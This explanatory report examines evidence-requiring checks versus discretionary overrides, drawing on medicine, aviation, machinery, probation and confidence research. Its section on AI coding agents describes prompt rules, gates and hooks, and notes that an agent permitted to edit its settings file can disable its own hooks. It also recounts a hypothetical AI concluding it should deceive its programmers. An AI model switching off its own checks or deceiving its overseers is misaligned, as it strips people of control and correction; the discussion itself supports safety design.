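# Evidence-Requiring Checks and Discretionary Overrides in Safety-Critical Procedures

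## Two kinds of check

A safety check is a point in a procedure at which work stops until some condition is met. Hospitals place checks before operations and risky prescriptions, airlines before take-off, factories between workers' hands and moving blades, and software teams between a change to a program and the people who use it. Courts have a similar check in the rules on what testimony a jury may hear. Checks differ in what allows a person to proceed. At an overridable gate, the person stopped may proceed on their own judgement, so feeling confident that all is well is enough. An evidence-requiring check opens only when someone has produced a specified result or object, however confident the person is and even if that confidence is justified.

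The American isotretinoin programme has run the same check both ways. The drug clears severe acne but causes severe birth defects, so a woman who could become pregnant needs a negative pregnancy test before she takes it. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006) traces the attempts to ensure this. From 1988 the manufacturer, Roche, printed the test as a requirement on the package insert but had no means of enforcing it. In a Roche-sponsored survey, 36% of the women had no test before starting. In 2002 a programme called SMART required prescribers to attach a yellow sticker to each prescription, certifying two negative tests and a choice of two forms of contraception. Pharmacists could not fill a prescription without it. Although 92% of women recalled a sticker, 34% of the women at risk of pregnancy had not had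 both tests.

The sticker amounts to a form with the question "Did you verify this?" on it. Its successor, iPLEDGE, which became mandatory in March 2006, requires the result itself. The prescriber enters two negative tests in a central database before treatment and another each month, and the pharmacist may dispense only if the database shows every requirement complete. Epps (2023), in *Isotretinoin Background and Regulatory History*, and other reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, explained that the system generates either a unique number for the prescription or a denial that stands until someone supplies what is missing.

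It is unclear whether this prevented more harm. In *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) found no evidence that iPLEDGE significantly reduced exposed pregnancies compared with SMART, but they had only 29 exposures, too few to rule out a real reduction. Any reduction would also be expected to be modest. Under SMART, about 13% of exposed pregnancies had begun before treatment, according to an estimate cited by Abroms and colleagues, so a perfect test before the first dose could have prevented roughly one in eight. Preventing most of the others depended on contraception, for which iPLEDGE still relies on what people report. The patient and prescriber each enter two methods, and the entries have to match.

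### Attestation and evidence

An attestation is a statement that something was done or is true, given without the result that would show it. Honest people make attestations out of habit, a problem that is better documented than lying.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared what staff recorded with what they did, using video and audio from one Copenhagen operating theatre. The hospital's version of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks off on a computer. Across 45 gynaecological operations, the medical records showed 89% of the items complete, but the video showed 47%. For the pause just before the first incision, which covers eight items and lasted a median of 42 seconds, the figures were 95% and 47%. The gap probably overstates how many checks the staff skipped, because the observers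 counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, and a nurse can read a wristband silently. But the checklist is partly meant to get these things said to the whole team, and the records didn't show that about half of them went unsaid.

Pilots make the same mistake in spoken callouts. *Preventing Rote Callouts*, a safety alert from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes four accidents in which a pilot announced the cockpit indication they expected without first checking it. At Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in 2010, a captain called "deployed" for the speedbrakes, the wing panels that help an airliner stop, when they had not moved. Having made the callout, the captain did not think to deploy them by hand, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The four accidents were chosen because they shared this fault, so they cannot show how often callouts go wrong.

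One remedy is to require more informative responses. The International Civil Aviation Organization advises that a checklist response give the item's actual status or value and avoid words like "set" or "checked", according to a pilot who quoted the guidance in the forum thread *checklist ambiguity* and admitted using such words for about 80% of items. This helps only partly. In Madrid in 2008, the first officer of an MD-82 called out the correct flap setting for take-off from expectation while the flaps were retracted. A value that the speaker can supply from memory is still an attestation, because evidence has to come from a source other than the belief being checked.

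### What opens the gate, who judges, who may waive

The SMART sticker looked strict because pharmacists had no discretion to fill a prescription without one, but the requirements for prescribers to obtain it were lax. People who argue about whether a check is "hard" or "soft" often confuse three things that a designer can set separately: the condition for proceeding, who judges whether it is met, and who may waive it.

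The weakest form is the reminder, which hardly counts as a gate because it never halts work. The literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes a soft stop as a warning that the user can dismiss, usually just by acknowledging it. Some hospital ordering systems also require a written reason, as *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* describes for blood tests and scans. Someone can read the reason later, but at the time of the decision, the person stopped is still the only judge of it.

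This report uses the definition of a hard stop from Powers and colleagues' (2018) systematic review of such alerts in electronic health records: the user either cannot take the action at all or can take it only if a third party overrides the block. Other sources use the term more loosely. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study of hospital administrators and prescribers, a "hard stop" is any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. Prescribers in that study described a prompt that made them tick yes or no to whether they were complying with the state's opioid law. This is a hard stop under the looser usage, but a soft stop by Powers and colleagues' definition, because the prescriber can get past it without anyone else's approval. The difference matters when reading trials that compare hard and soft stops.

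*Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of ISO's international standard on interlocks, defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions from operating under specified conditions, generally for as long as a guard is open. A switch on the guard detects whether it is open, so the decision to stop the machine doesn't depend on a discussion between people.

| Form | What opens it | Who judges | Who may waive it |
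|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing; work never halts | The person who sees it | No waiver needed |
| Soft stop | A click | The person stopped | The person stopped |
| Soft stop with a written reason | A typed reason | The person stopped, with possible review later | The person stopped |
| Hard stop with a third party | A met condition, or the third party's consent | Software or the third party | The third party |
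| Interlock | A physical or technical state, such as a closed guard | A switch, sensor or program | Nobody in normal use |

"Evidence-requiring" has no row of its own because it describes an answer in the second column. A hard stop may not require evidence. For example, a pharmacist who agrees by telephone to an unusual dose gives a second opinion, which may be valuable, but nobody has supplied a test result. A check can also be strict about evidence but leave the judgment to someone involved in the decision. In iPLEDGE the prescriber enters the test result, and Epps listed reporting a different result among the examples of non-compliance covered by a policy the manufacturers drew up in 2008. The changes that the FDA approved in February 2026 go further. According to FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, prescribers may accept home tests during treatment if they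 have procedures against misread and falsified tests. The test before the first dose must still take place in a medical setting.

### Rules, gates and hooks

The three questions also clarify the terms used for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with software tools. Here the worker that a check must stop is a model that receives its instructions as text. In 2026, Jesse Vincent, the developer of Superpowers, a set of working methods for coding agents, distinguished between rules, gates and hooks.

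A rule is an instruction such as "verify claims with web research before asserting them". An agent can break it without seeming to decide to, because an answer drawn from its training data seems solid and it skips the search. A gate turns the same instruction into a sequence with a condition. When the agent starts to form a claim about what exists, it must search the web and have the URLs of the pages it found before it makes the claim. Without URLs, it may offer only a guess, labelled as one. Vincent distinguishes a gate from a rule by whether the wording raises a concrete question that the agent cannot answer when it is about to skip the step. An agent can too easily answer yes to "Did I verify this?", but "Do I have URLs?" is harder to get wrong because it either has some or has none.

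Vincent got this account by asking an agent how it understood the difference, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause. Vincent also reports that gates work very well, but gives no counts. The logic of the test holds without them, and it is the same logic that separates the yellow sticker from the test result. A gate in a prompt still leaves the agent to judge whether the condition holds and to waive it, since nothing outside the agent prevents it from going on. The gate is therefore worded as an evidence-requiring check but works as an overridable gate, though one that is harder to pass by inattention.

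A hook is ordinary software that runs when the agent takes a certain kind of action. Vincent compares a rule to being told to look before crossing the street, a gate to a drill of looking left, right and left again and confirming each time that there are no vehicles, and a hook to a crossing guard who holds out an arm. Anthropic's guide to hooks for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example of a script that runs just before the agent edits a file. If the file's location is on a list of protected ones, the script exits with code 2, which blocks the edit and returns the reason to the model.

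The three questions also have separate answers for hooks. A script that exits with code 2 blocks the action, but most other error codes let it proceed with a notice in the transcript, so a script that crashes will usually not block anything. The judge may be a fixed script, a second model that returns a yes or no, or another agent that reads the files and runs the tests before deciding. One line in a settings file disables all hooks except those in an organisation's centrally managed settings, so an agent with permission to edit that file can waive its own check.

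### Two directions, two errors

"Override" can mean continuing despite a stop, as when a doctor dismisses a warning and sends the prescription, or stopping something that would have continued, as when a supervisor halts an agent halfway through a task. Wrongly continuing can cause the harm that the check was meant to prevent, while wrongly stopping often only wastes time, so many designs make stopping easy. An interlocking guard, as ISO defines it, keeps a machine from starting while the guard is open. If someone opens the guard while the machine is running, the control system sends a stop command without requiring evidence that a stop is needed.

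Stopping is not always the safer choice. In *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, Wan and Bolton (2021) adopt design theorist Donald Norman's idea of a lock-in, a constraint that prevents someone from ending an operation too early. They also rank constraints by how much each reduces resilience, meaning people's freedom to improvise when something happens that the designers did not foresee, and recommend the least restrictive constraint that prevents a given error.

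That recommendation reflects a trade-off common to all checks. A check can block a safe action (a false stop) or let a dangerous one through (a missed hazard). Unless the evidence improves, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that a check catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. It will stop 95 dangerous actions and 495 safe ones, and miss 5 hazards. Most people would call this check accurate, but about five in six of its stops are false, so a user who learns to expect false alarms will usually be right.

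iPLEDGE has had to choose its place on this scale repeatedly. A pregnancy test cannot detect a conception in its first days, so a woman who missed the seven-day window for collecting her first prescription had to wait 19 days before testing again. At the meeting where Epps spoke, the FDA medical officer Wenjie Sun gave the figures behind the number: in a study that tested 221 women daily, 40–66% of pregnancies were detectable 7 to 10 days after conception, 90% at 14 days and 97% at 19. Each extra day of waiting finds a few more pregnancies and withholds the drug for another day from every woman who is not pregnant. The FDA has now decided that the wait costs too much. Its February 2026 changes allow an immediate repeat test, and FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026) put the start date back from August to 15 November. Some false stops had no such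 excuse. In its first months the programme imposed a 23-day lockout on men too if they collected their capsules late.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Requiring evidence of the wrong thing can also produce both, as in an incident Meiklejohn (2026) describes in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*. AI agents were writing code for a live-music app, and a software gate admitted a change only with a permit file that pointed to passing tests. A change to the chat feature met this requirement, but its tests had examined the page while it was still loading. Once loaded, the page crashed, and the whole app went blank during a concert. The quickest repair was to restore the previous version, but the gate treated this as another change that had to pass about ten minutes of checks. Meiklejohn bypassed the gate and rolled the app back directly at the hosting service.

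## When an operator's confidence is worth trusting

Someone who bypasses a gate, as Meiklejohn did during the concert, relies on their own confidence that the action is safe. A designer who makes a check overridable relies in advance on the confidence of everyone it will stop. How wise this is depends on how often people who feel sure are right. Researchers have measured this in several kinds of expert, most often doctors.

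### How well confidence tracks accuracy

In an online experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received each case in stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test, and after each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence out of 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. The more confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. This is a problem for a safety check, because people who are wrong but confident are then the least likely to look for the evidence that would correct them.

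Four cases is a small sample, and almost nobody solved the harder two. But the same pattern appears in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, in which participants judged seven cases. On the easiest, 69.8% were right and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the hardest, only 34.9% were right, but average confidence was still 6.3.

*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviews 77 studies in which medical staff or students rated their confidence in a diagnosis. Only 33 analysed whether confidence matched accuracy. Another 24 measured both without analysing the match, and 20 did not measure accuracy, mostly because nobody could establish the correct diagnosis. Across the 33, confidence rarely matched accuracy. Some groups were overconfident, especially on complex cases, while trainees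 were sometimes underconfident. More than half of the 77 studies used written cases, and the reviewers did not grade the studies' quality, so the review is better evidence that the mismatch is widespread than of how large it is.

It also suggests why clinicians' confidence may not match their accuracy. Accuracy depended more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathered, while confidence depended more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one of the studies, extra details about a patient made clinicians more confident even though the details had no diagnostic value. In another, a wrong patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians to the wrong diagnosis, but their confidence stayed fairly high.

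### Being surer when right

An operator's confidence is useful for deciding when to override a check only if the operator feels surer that a case is safe when it is safe than when it is dangerous. Psychologists call this ability discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity. It differs from calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose that 84% of a machine's alarms are false, and that an operator is 84% sure that each one is false. The operator is perfectly calibrated, but the confidence is useless for choosing which alarms to override because it is the same every time.

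In *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) measured both properties in 52 French physicians. Each read 60 descriptions of patients with headaches, decided whether the patient needed urgent investigation, and marked their confidence on a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). Half of the descriptions contained at least one warning sign, such as a sudden onset or a fever. On average, the physicians were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident, and 46 of the 52 were overconfident.

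The physicians had only a slight sense of when they were wrong. A typical physician was 4 percentage points more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Their average confidence was 87.7% for patients they rightly judged not urgent and 84.2% for urgent patients they missed, which is the comparison that matters for a safety check. They were also just as confident about patients with one warning sign, the sort of case a check exists to catch, as about patients with more. Yet the median share of correct answers was 57.7% for descriptions with one warning sign and 87.5% for those with two or more.

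Skin specialists were more accurate when they were confident, but they were also more likely to leave a malignant patch without immediate further testing. Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma*, had 157 dermatologists and trainees assess magnified photographs of dark patches on the face. Laboratory examination had already established which patches were malignant. Participants correctly distinguished malignant patches from others 78.1% of the time when confident and 61.4% when not. They also chose between a biopsy, a further non-invasive scan, and a follow-up appointment alone. Confident participants chose only follow-up for 32.4% of the malignant patches, and unconfident ones for 14.3%. Unconfident participants more often ordered the biopsy or scan that could reveal a mistake, so their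 wrong answers probably did less harm.

More experienced participants were more confident but no more accurate. Those with less than a year's practice with the magnifying instrument were confident in 28% of their assessments, compared with 64.5% for those with more than eight years, but both groups were right about 71% of the time. The experienced group managed malignant patches somewhat better, sending 19.7% of them to follow-up, compared with 23.3% for the beginners. The test used only photographs, so participants could not question or examine a patient, which may have kept the experienced group from using some of what they had learned.

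Other research gives more reason to trust confidence. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians making judgements about mental health and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. They presented this as stronger than scholars had assumed, and the true figure may be higher because they found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results. Still, a correlation of 0.15 means that confidence accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was also stronger for problems that were common among the people judged, so confidence may be a worse guide in safety checks, most of which guard against rare events.

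*Periodontal precision* surveyed dentists and dental students in Asian countries, who classified cases of gum disease. Participants who were more confident on average also tended to be more accurate on average, with a correlation of 0.36. This could help a manager decide whom to trust, but it does not show that any one dentist felt surer about the cases they got right. Each dentist's confidence varied little from case to case.

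The best evidence from real patients concerns physicians' doubt. In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) followed 515 people admitted through a Swiss emergency department. The treating physician rated the difficulty of the diagnosis from 1 to 5 on the day of admission, before anybody knew the outcome. Raters later found that the emergency diagnosis had been wrong, missed or late in 52 cases. Each extra point of difficulty was associated with 42% higher odds of such a discrepancy, so a case rated 5 had about four times the odds of one rated 1. The researchers rightly call this exploratory, since the link was statistically significant only after they adjusted for other factors. They also had questionnaires for only 515 of 3,971 admissions. But the finding fits the dermatologists' behaviour,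 in that a physician's sense that a case is difficult is often useful information for colleagues.

An operator can also doubt one thing and be confident about another. A doctor may not know which infection a patient has and still be right that the patient should not go home. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (2026) takes its title from a physician who went on to say that they were confident about what the patient needed. An override depends on confidence that the action is safe, but most of the studies above measured confidence in the diagnosis.

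### Where people learn to judge their own judgement

Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts whose confidence deserves trust. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters in American programmes could reliably assign probabilities to rain and to the day's highest and lowest temperatures. A 70% forecast of rain is reliable if it rains on about 70% of the days given that forecast.

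The difference between forecasters and the doctors above probably has more to do with their work than with their character. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how expert intuition fails, while Gary Klein spent much of his showing how well it can work, for example in fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have practised in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who met both conditions, could pick out babies with a life-threatening infection before blood tests turned positive, although at first they could not explain how. People who predict share prices or distant political events do not meet the first condition, however long they practise.

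Kahneman and Klein concluded that mistaken intuitions feel the same as sound ones, so neither the person who has an intuition nor anyone else can judge it by how strong it feels. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is thin or redundant. Judging an intuition therefore requires looking at the environment and the person's chances to learn it, task by task, because skill often covers only part of a job. Auditors, for instance, can be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, someone who performs an operation well may have no special skill at telling which alarms about it are false.

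Responding to alarms is a poor way to learn that skill. When operators stop, they often never learn whether the alarm was right. If they go ahead, usually nothing bad happens, because most alarms are false, and each uneventful override feels like proof of good judgement. Robin Hogarth calls settings that teach the wrong lesson "wicked" environments. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling each patient's tongue, without washing hands in between, and so spread the disease and made the predictions come true.

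Two experiments with newer technology support the same conclusion, though both are small or limited in what they measured. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a robot explore and stepped in when they thought it needed help. Their average confidence in their interventions was 7.0 for novices, 4.2 for people of intermediate skill and 6.8 for experts. The novices nevertheless intervened worse than the experienced participants, and in some scenarios the robot did better alone. Only 19 people gave ratings, so the averages are rough, but a supervisor could not have told the experts from the novices by their confidence alone.

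In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants tried to spot faked videos and received feedback on their mistakes. They were overconfident on both sets of videos, and their confidence correlated with their performance on only one. They rated their confidence once per set, after all the judging, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback improved their calibration. Aiyer and colleagues found studies in which feedback during training improved clinicians' calibration, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's account.

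### A worked example

The imaginary check described earlier stops 95 of 100 hazardous operations and 495 of 9,900 safe ones. These figures and the ones that follow are made up for illustration. If each stop counts as an alarm, 95 of the 590 alarms are genuine, so an operation that sets off the alarm has a 16.1% chance of being hazardous.

Suppose operators feel confident that all is well in 90% of safe alarms and 80% of hazardous ones. They are more confident when they are right, as the French physicians were. The outcome depends on the rule they follow.

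If confident operators may override the check, they allow about 446 safe operations and 76 hazardous ones. Another 5 hazardous operations never set off the alarm, so 81 of the 100 hazardous operations go ahead. The check still stops about 50 safe operations that the operators felt unsure about.

If nobody may override, 5 hazards go ahead and the check wrongly stops 495 safe operations.

If a separate test decides whether an operation goes ahead after an alarm, the result depends on the test's accuracy. Suppose the test clears 98% of safe operations and 5% of hazardous ones. It then clears about 5 of the 95 hazardous operations that set off the alarm, so about 10 hazardous operations go ahead, including those that never set off the alarm. The test also wrongly holds back about 10 safe operations. This procedure requires 590 tests.

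The override does so badly because operators' confidence hardly changes the odds. An operation with an alarm has a 16.1% chance of being hazardous. When operators feel confident that the operation is safe, the chance is 14.6% (76 of about 521 alarms), which is 1.5 percentage points lower.

The dermatologists' results come surprisingly close to this. Cartocci and colleagues' counts include 1,004 assessments that ended in a recommendation of follow-up only, which amounts to letting the patient go without a biopsy or scan. In 223 of these (22%), the patch was malignant. The dermatologist felt confident about 714 of the follow-up decisions, and in 138 of those (19%) the patch was malignant. The collection held far more malignant patches than an ordinary clinic would see, so the percentages themselves would not carry over, but the share of malignant patches was only slightly lower among the confident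 decisions.

A dermatologist's doubt changed the estimated risk of malignancy more than their confidence did. Of the 290 follow-up decisions that the dermatologists felt less than confident about, 85 (29%) concerned a malignant patch. In the worked example, 28% of the alarms that leave operators unsure are genuine. When people feel confident most of the time, doubt is rarer and more informative than confidence. A check can use this by letting anyone who feels unsure stop the work, even if it does not let anyone who feels sure continue.

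### When an override pays

In the example, letting confident operators continue avoids about 446 false stops but lets through 76 more hazards. Overrides are therefore worth allowing only if a missed hazard is less than about 5.9 times as harmful as a false stop (446 ÷ 76). They are clearly not worth allowing if a false stop means a ten-minute delay and a missed hazard means an injury.

The general form uses the likelihood ratio of confidence, which is how many times more often operators feel confident when an alarm is false than when it is genuine. In the example it is 90% ÷ 80%, or 1.125. Confidence divides the odds that an alarm is genuine by this number, so a ratio of 1 would mean that confidence carries no information at all. An override pays when

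likelihood ratio of confidence > (genuine alarms ÷ false alarms) × (cost of a missed hazard ÷ cost of a false stop)

With 95 genuine and 495 false alarms, the ratio of genuine to false alarms is 0.19. If a missed hazard is as bad as 20 false stops, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 0.19 × 20, or 3.8. If it is as bad as 100, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 19. Operators who are confident that an alarm is false in 90% of false alarms would then have to be wrongly confident in fewer than 5% of genuine ones. The separate test has a likelihood ratio of 98% ÷ 5%, or 19.6, which is just above 19.

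If the operators felt confident in only 10% of the hazardous alarms instead of 80%, and nothing else changed, their likelihood ratio would rise to 9. The chance that an operation they feel confident about is hazardous would fall to 2.1%. They would let 9 or 10 hazardous operations proceed instead of 76, which makes discretion a serious option. The table gives the total cost of each rule, counting one false stop as 1. These totals use unrounded counts and exclude the cost of the 590 tests.

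| Rule | Hazards that go ahead | False stops | Cost if a missed hazard equals 5 false stops | Cost if it equals 20 | Cost if it equals 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 100 | 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Override when confident (80% of hazardous alarms) | 81 | 50 | 455 | 1,670 | 8,150 |
| Override when confident (10% of hazardous alarms) | 14–15 | 50 | 122 | 340 | 1,500 |
| No override | 5 | 495 | 520 | 595 | 995 |
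| Separate test | 10 | 10 | 59 | 205 | 985 |

In the middle column, operators with good judgement have a total loss of 340, compared with 595 under the strict rule. The separate test lowers the loss to 205, but that figure leaves out the time spent running 590 tests. If each test adds more than about 0.23 of the loss from a false stop, the good operators do better. So when operators can tell real hazards from false alarms, a test that takes nearly as long as the delay it prevents is not worth running. In the last column, the strict rule does better than even the good operators, and the test improves on it so slightly that almost any added loss from testing would cancel the gain. In the first column, where hazards do little harm, even operators with poor judgement do slightly better than a ban on overrides.

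A more accurate alarm leaves less room for discretion. If the alarm sounded on only 99 safe operations instead of 495, nearly half of all alarms would be genuine. If a missed hazard counts as much as 20 false stops, the likelihood ratio required to justify an override would then rise from 3.8 to about 19. Overrides are easiest to justify when alarms are usually wrong, but operators may keep overriding out of habit after an upgrade.

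Anyone applying the condition has to measure the likelihood ratio among alarms, not across the whole job. Alarms tend to go off in unusual cases, and the internists' results suggest that confidence is least informative there. The dermatologists' follow-up decisions give a ratio of about 1.2, close to the discouraging version of the example and far from the 9 of the encouraging one. The ratio also has to come from data on the people in question, whether they are judges departing from a risk score or programmers approving AI-written code.

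Measuring how reliable operators' confidence is takes many operations. Suppose a department records its operators' confidence at every alarm and, after 20 genuine ones, finds that they felt confident the alarm was false in just 2. That looks like the encouraging 10%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. At 32% the likelihood ratio would be 2.8, which is too low if a missed hazard is as bad as 20 false stops. In the example, even 20 genuine alarms would take about 2,100 operations to collect. Until a department has such a record, it has no measured evidence that its staff can tell which alarms are false.

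### Deciding in advance

The calculation shows whether overrides help on average, but the person at the alarm is dealing with a single case and may have a reason to think it is different. One argument for stopping them anyway draws on Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to bind him tighter if he begged for release. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story as a model of rational self-binding, in which someone who can foresee that their judgement will fail at a particular moment is wise to give up the power to act on it beforehand. If Ulysses had told his crew to release him when he said he really meant it, the ropes would have been useless, because under the spell of the song he would have meant it.

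Letting the operator decide when an exception applies has the same flaw. In the first version of the worked example, a rule of "never override, unless you are sure" seems strict, but it would let through 76 of the 95 hazards that set off the alarm and keep only a fifth of the alarm's protection.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to ethics in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). He defended rules against doing certain things "even if it's the right thing to do", because a person who concludes that such an act is right is probably mistaken. People tend to reason towards conclusions that suit them, so when someone decides to rob a bank for the greater good, corrupted reasoning is a likelier explanation than a real exception. Some kinds of action also occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person deciding did not consider. Yudkowsky did not deny that real exceptions exist, but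 he compared them to winning lottery tickets. Nobody can know beforehand that a ticket will win, so nobody is justified in buying one.

Yudkowsky started with a hypothetical AI system whose programmers had not finished setting its goals. If the system ever concluded that it ought to deceive them, the most likely explanation would be that something had gone wrong with its goals. He proposed a rule that this conclusion should automatically shut the system down, without letting it first judge whether shutting down was a good idea, because a system with faulty goals would probably decide against it. He admitted that he did not know the mathematics that would make such a rule hold in a system able to rewrite itself.

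Yudkowsky considered the objection that people who know their reasoning is biased could allow for the bias and calculate again. For instance, an operator who has read the worked example knows that feeling sure lowers the risk only from 16.1% to 14.6%, and can discount the feeling. Yudkowsky answered that the second calculation uses the same faulty judgement as the first: "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He also said that everyone he had seen revise their ethics had made them more lenient, though this is only his impression of the people who argued with him.

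There is better evidence on whether second thoughts help, but it is mixed. Aiyer and colleagues found that asking clinicians to reflect on a diagnosis without guidance, or sending them on a course, did not seem to improve their accuracy or calibration. Asking them to consider alternative diagnoses improved both in one study. So people can correct their own judgement to some extent, but they need a specific question, and general awareness of bias does little.

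The self-binding argument assumes that the hazard also impairs the operator's judgement, which is the assumption that most needs checking. It holds for Ulysses, because the song that endangers him also destroys his judgement. The argument loses its force where confidence has little to do with the hazard, or falls when the hazard is present. In the second version of the example, the rule with the exception "unless you are sure" still stops 85 or 86 of the 95 hazards, about nine-tenths.

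The other difficulty is that a fixed rule must sometimes be wrong, because it generalises. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made this central to his account of rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant that bans dogs to spare its customers a nuisance also turns away the dog that would have slept under the table. If the owner lets in every dog that seems unlikely to cause trouble, the ban has no effect, and the owner is back to judging each animal. On Schauer's account, a rule constrains people only if it holds in some cases where following it defeats its own purpose. Anyone who wants the protection of a fixed rule therefore has to accept those cases. In the worked example there are 495 false stops, and telling people to use the rule sensibly cannot reduce that number to zero.

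Sometimes the consequences are terrible. Yudkowsky's example is the sinking of a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War. The watchman found the saboteurs on board and agreed to overlook them because he believed they were fleeing the Gestapo. Their leader considered warning him but decided against it to protect the mission. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky had just proposed a rule against ever murdering an innocent person who has helped you, but he wrote that he could not say a word against what the saboteurs did. He came to doubt that he could endorse any rule that binds in every possible situation.

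Schauer's point means that designers should count the wrong results in advance and decide whether they are acceptable, not that they should leave the decision to the person at the alarm. Designers can be overconfident too, and they cannot see the particular case. Kahneman and Klein accept that formal procedures often beat human judgement, but they list stable conditions among the requirements for this, and a rule that suited last year's work may not suit this year's. They also credit real experts with noticing when a situation fits no familiar pattern, which a fixed rule cannot do. But designers can look at the record of 590 alarms together, while the operator sees only one, under pressure to get on with the job.

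So when an exception is written matters more than whether one exists. Yudkowsky warned against waiting until you are tempted before asking whether you are wiser than your rules. The designers of the live-music app's gate could have written an exception beforehand for restoring any version that had already run without a crash. Meiklejohn would then not have needed the bypass, and the exception would have depended on a fact in the release log instead of on how sure anyone felt that night.

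## What happens when people may override

Few organisations record how sure their staff feel each time a check stops them, but many record what the staff did and what happened afterwards. Probation services, a bail court and airlines have large records of this kind, covering trained people who could override a rule or recommendation they thought wrong, and often did. These records also allow a test of the best-known argument for giving people that freedom.

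### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the argument for overrides its usual form in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that mostly favoured formulas over experts. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor's doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because hardly anyone in its data had one, but this fact alone is enough to reject its prediction.

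The person on the spot may have what economists call private information, meaning facts that the formula does not use. That person also needs the skill to tell which of those facts matter, and how much. A broken leg takes almost no skill to weigh, since anyone can see it and its effect is nearly certain. A probation officer's sense that someone is hiding something is also private information, but it is much harder to weigh.

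Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. The three psychologists suggested that clinicians might do better than the formula if they departed from it more rarely, but said that nobody had properly tested this.

### Raising an offender's risk level

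Probation services in the United States and Canada score people under supervision on how likely they are to offend again. In the US federal system, an officer rates each person on 15 factors covering areas such as criminal history, work and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18 points, puts the person at one of four risk levels, and that level determines how closely officers supervise them. Officers may override the level if they think the score misstates the person's risk. Supporters of overrides make Meehl's argument that an investigation turns up facts about a person that no fixed list can include.

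Researchers test this by comparing how well the original and adjusted risk levels predict who gets arrested again. Their usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores .5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight such tools. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the AUC was .674 (95% CI .638 to .711) before the override and .593 (.540 to .646) after it. Given one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the original levels ranked the two correctly about 67% of the time, compared with about 59% for the levels that assessors chose instead. The confidence intervals overlap only slightly.

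Most overrides make the assessment harsher. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision* (2021), which used records on 40,539 people, assessors overrode the tool's risk level in 15.4% of cases and raised it in 94.1% of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. One plausible reason assessors mostly raise levels is that they may have to answer for a later crime if they lower someone's level, while nobody is likely to complain if they are too careful.

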